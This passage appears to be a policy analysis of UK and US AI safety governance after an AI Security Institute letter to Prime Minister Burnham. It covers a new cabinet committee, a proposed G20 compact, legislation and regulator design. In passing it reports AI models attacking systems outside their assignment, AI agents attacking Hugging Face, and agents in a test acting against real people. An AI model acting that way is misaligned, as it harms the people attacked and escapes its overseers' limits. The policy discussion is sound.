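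The letter's most practical point is that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, adds that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. Pre-deployment testing is badly suited to this danger because, by the time an institute tests a model in the week before launch, the developer may already have used it to build its successor.

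### What followed the letter

Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and read passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes him reading out the words "highly uncertain". He then added his own, stronger judgement that AI was "at the tipping point". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gave the institute's conclusion without the words "highly uncertain".

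Burnham had other reasons to act that day. A cyber-attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and he told MPs that the attackers had probably used AI. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. Some of his announcements continued earlier plans.

| Step | Connection with the letter | Position at the start of December 2026 |
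|---|---|---|
| Publication and evidence to the Liaison Committee | Direct | Done on 30 November |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Announced the same day; the AI minister already had a Cabinet seat | Announced, with Burnham as chair |
| Manchester Compact, a proposed G20 agreement | Announced the same day; MPs were already examining a global convention | Proposal for November 2027 |
| International standards | Promised in the letter; the institute had begun related work by October | Drafts promised within weeks |
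| Extra money for AI testing and cyber defence | None, because the Budget was in October | Promised in the Budget |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | None, because the bill was already planned | Not yet law |
| Reviews of government cyber defences | Mainly a response to the attack | Ordered |

The AI Cabinet Committee is the clearest institutional change, because it gives ministers a regular forum to consider the institute's findings. Burnham had already raised AI's standing before then. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had a seat at the Cabinet table by September. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he had needed persuading to make that appointment and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

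In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the new committee appears alongside another £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. The government had settled that sum weeks before the date on de Zoete and Burnikell's letter, so the money should not be credited to the letter.

### The proposed G20 compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles, which he calls guardrails:

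- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third principle would suit the UK institute, but "independent experts" could equally mean private auditors. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, many of which have no comparable body.

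The leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham said that waiting until then would be too late, so the institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia describes the planned drafts as voluntary industry standards for monitoring advanced models, making automated research more transparent and managing risk. Each developer now decides how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it stays within its own limit.

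G20 declarations have no legal force and normally need every member's agreement. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's plan with President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An agreement without the United States would exclude the government with the most influence over leading developers. The draft standards could still be useful without a compact, because companies and other governments can adopt them separately, as many evaluators have adopted the institute's software.

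The institute gave ministers new evidence the day after Burnham's appearance. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to gain control of Zero Energy, a network the institute had spent five months building and securing. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute had not previously seen models conduct original security research on their own. Because the institute ran the test itself, the result did not depend on a developer's figures. But the test measured hacking, so it could not settle how quickly AI would improve itself.

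### British legislation

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". No such bill had appeared by the end of November 2026, and Burnham's office did not announce one with his other plans.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would mostly place duties on the likely victims of an AI-enabled attack. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage IT for others, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have also promised an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should cover government services. None of the government's 30 November announcements would use the bill to give the institute a right to test models.

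Parliament was moving faster than ministers. On 4 September, in a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. In October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four developers, then the institute and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This order allowed MPs to put the former employees' evidence to the companies and ask the government's own testers about it the same day.

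The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions on 18 November, 11 days before the date of the letter to Burnham. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims, require incident reports and stop a release. Another concerns developers' internal use of models, the problem that de Zoete and Burnikell raised with the prime minister.

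By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027. Until then, its position on the ten gaps remains open.

The institute's technical success can weaken the case for a law, because ministers can point to tests that companies already accept. Its loss of access in September strengthened the case. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but argues that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

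### American laws and private auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they use outside assessors and take account of national and international standards. The law does not require them to hire an assessor or submit a model to the US centre. The centre could still gain some influence through the law, because a developer that ignored a well-known national standard would have to publish a framework that left the standard out.

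New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. It gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office will need technical advice, and neither state can direct a federal agency to provide it.

Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 are to hire private auditors by the end of the year, CNA reported. The US centre's role is unclear. It could write common instructions for the auditors, much as public bodies set standards for the private firms that audit company accounts. Without such instructions, two companies could both announce a successful audit after very different tests.

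Some American proposals include compulsory powers, but would not necessarily give them to the centre. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency compulsory access, while the main Senate bill on the centre would keep the centre advisory. OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing by the centre.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a law requiring developers to assess risks and allow outside evaluators inside the company. He also wanted the US government to have authority to halt development of a model that became too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

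Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, so even one with sincere concerns has a commercial reason to prefer a law that would slow its American rivals too.

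### The case for legal powers

More than 100 British parliamentarians supported a campaign for binding AI rules in December 2025, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. DSIT replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep up with the technology. Existing regulators cover many uses of AI, and the financial regulator, for example, can act if a bank uses a model badly. But no sector regulator is obviously responsible for a developer that uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

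Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the dangers behind Labour's promise were hypothetical in 2024 but have since become real. He points to the thousands of unknown security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found. Mythos is good evidence that a single model can affect a whole country's security, but weaker evidence that the government needs any particular power, because Anthropic limited the model's release without being legally required to.

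Supporters most want the power to guarantee access, but Britain might struggle to enforce it. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That could work for a model with many paying customers in Britain, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not offered to any organisation outside the United States. Byrne's committee accepts that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction.

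A company facing a British legal demand and a conflicting White House request might postpone its British launch. In October, diplomacy restored the institute's access to new American models after 17 days, probably sooner than a court case would have, although access to Mythos 5.1 may not have been restored.

A duty to respond looks easier to enforce, at least for products on sale in Britain. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". For example, OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra and the institute's test gave opposite results. A duty to respond would have made OpenAI explain publicly how it weighed them, though the company could still have released the model on the same day.

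### The case against

The first objection is that developers would become less candid. In 2025 OpenAI let the institute's testers read its internal rules and the reasoning of its monitoring models. If the same testers could fine the company, its lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the law required. The institute could then learn less about how models work, even with a guaranteed right to access them.

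Manufacturers send experts to help the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents even though it can issue subpoenas, which shows that legal powers and cooperation can coexist. But the board cannot punish them, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The example therefore supports giving an AI institute a right to evidence more than a power to fine. A more direct test will be whether developers are less open with the European AI Office, which has had both powers since August 2026, than with the UK institute.

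Enforcement powers would also slow some of the institutes' work. The British and American institutes published their preliminary results on Kimi K3 within a week of its release, although the margin of error was wide. If the same results could have led to a ban, the institutes would have needed stronger evidence, and Moonshot AI would have expected time to challenge it.

Combining research with enforcement would also create a problem because the UK institute does dangerous work itself. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations. If the institute had been responsible for enforcing a law on containing such agents, it would have had to investigate its own staff. Its researchers might also hesitate to publish tentative findings that a company could quote against them in court.

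*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a 2025 opinion article in LabourList, proposes making the institute the regulator under a law that would ban the pursuit of superintelligence. The institute has the technical expertise, but it would also have to hire people who can inspect companies, prepare legal cases and defend decisions on appeal, while still struggling to match developers' pay for researchers.

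### An adviser beside a regulator

A government could instead keep the institute advisory and create a separate regulator that uses the institute's evidence. Byrne's committee favours a similar division in principle. It wants government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and research to inform that decision. The United States divides aviation oversight in roughly this way, with one body investigating accidents and another able to ground aircraft.

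Deciding what the institute must tell the regulator is difficult. Developers will treat its researchers as inspectors if it reports everything, but the regulator will have to repeat the tests if it reports nothing. The law could separate voluntary research from formal testing. Developers would continue to share models voluntarily for research, and the institute would keep most of what it learned confidential. The regulator could also order a formal test, which the institute would carry out under published rules. The institute would have to report any serious and immediate danger it found in either kind of work.

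Under this arrangement, after the institute found that GPT-6 Astra had attacked systems outside its assignment, the regulator could have asked OpenAI for an explanation and, if the answer was poor, ordered a second test with the normal safeguards on. Only the regulator would have decided whether the result justified restricting the model. OpenAI could have appealed against that decision without suing the researchers it worked with every week.

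Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a more modest version for the private market. The institute would help set requirements for companies that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the companies that met them. Public bodies could then buy tests from certified firms. The institute would need no power over developers, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate. The arrangement would also give the institute a stake in the success of an industry whose standards it helped to write.

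Both arrangements need more specialists than Britain's government now employs. A regulator with no engineers of its own could not judge the soundness of the institute's advice or of a developer's objection to it. If it recruited them from the institute, it would weaken the body whose evidence it needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. The government would therefore have to pay for the regulator's experts separately and begin hiring them well before the first case.
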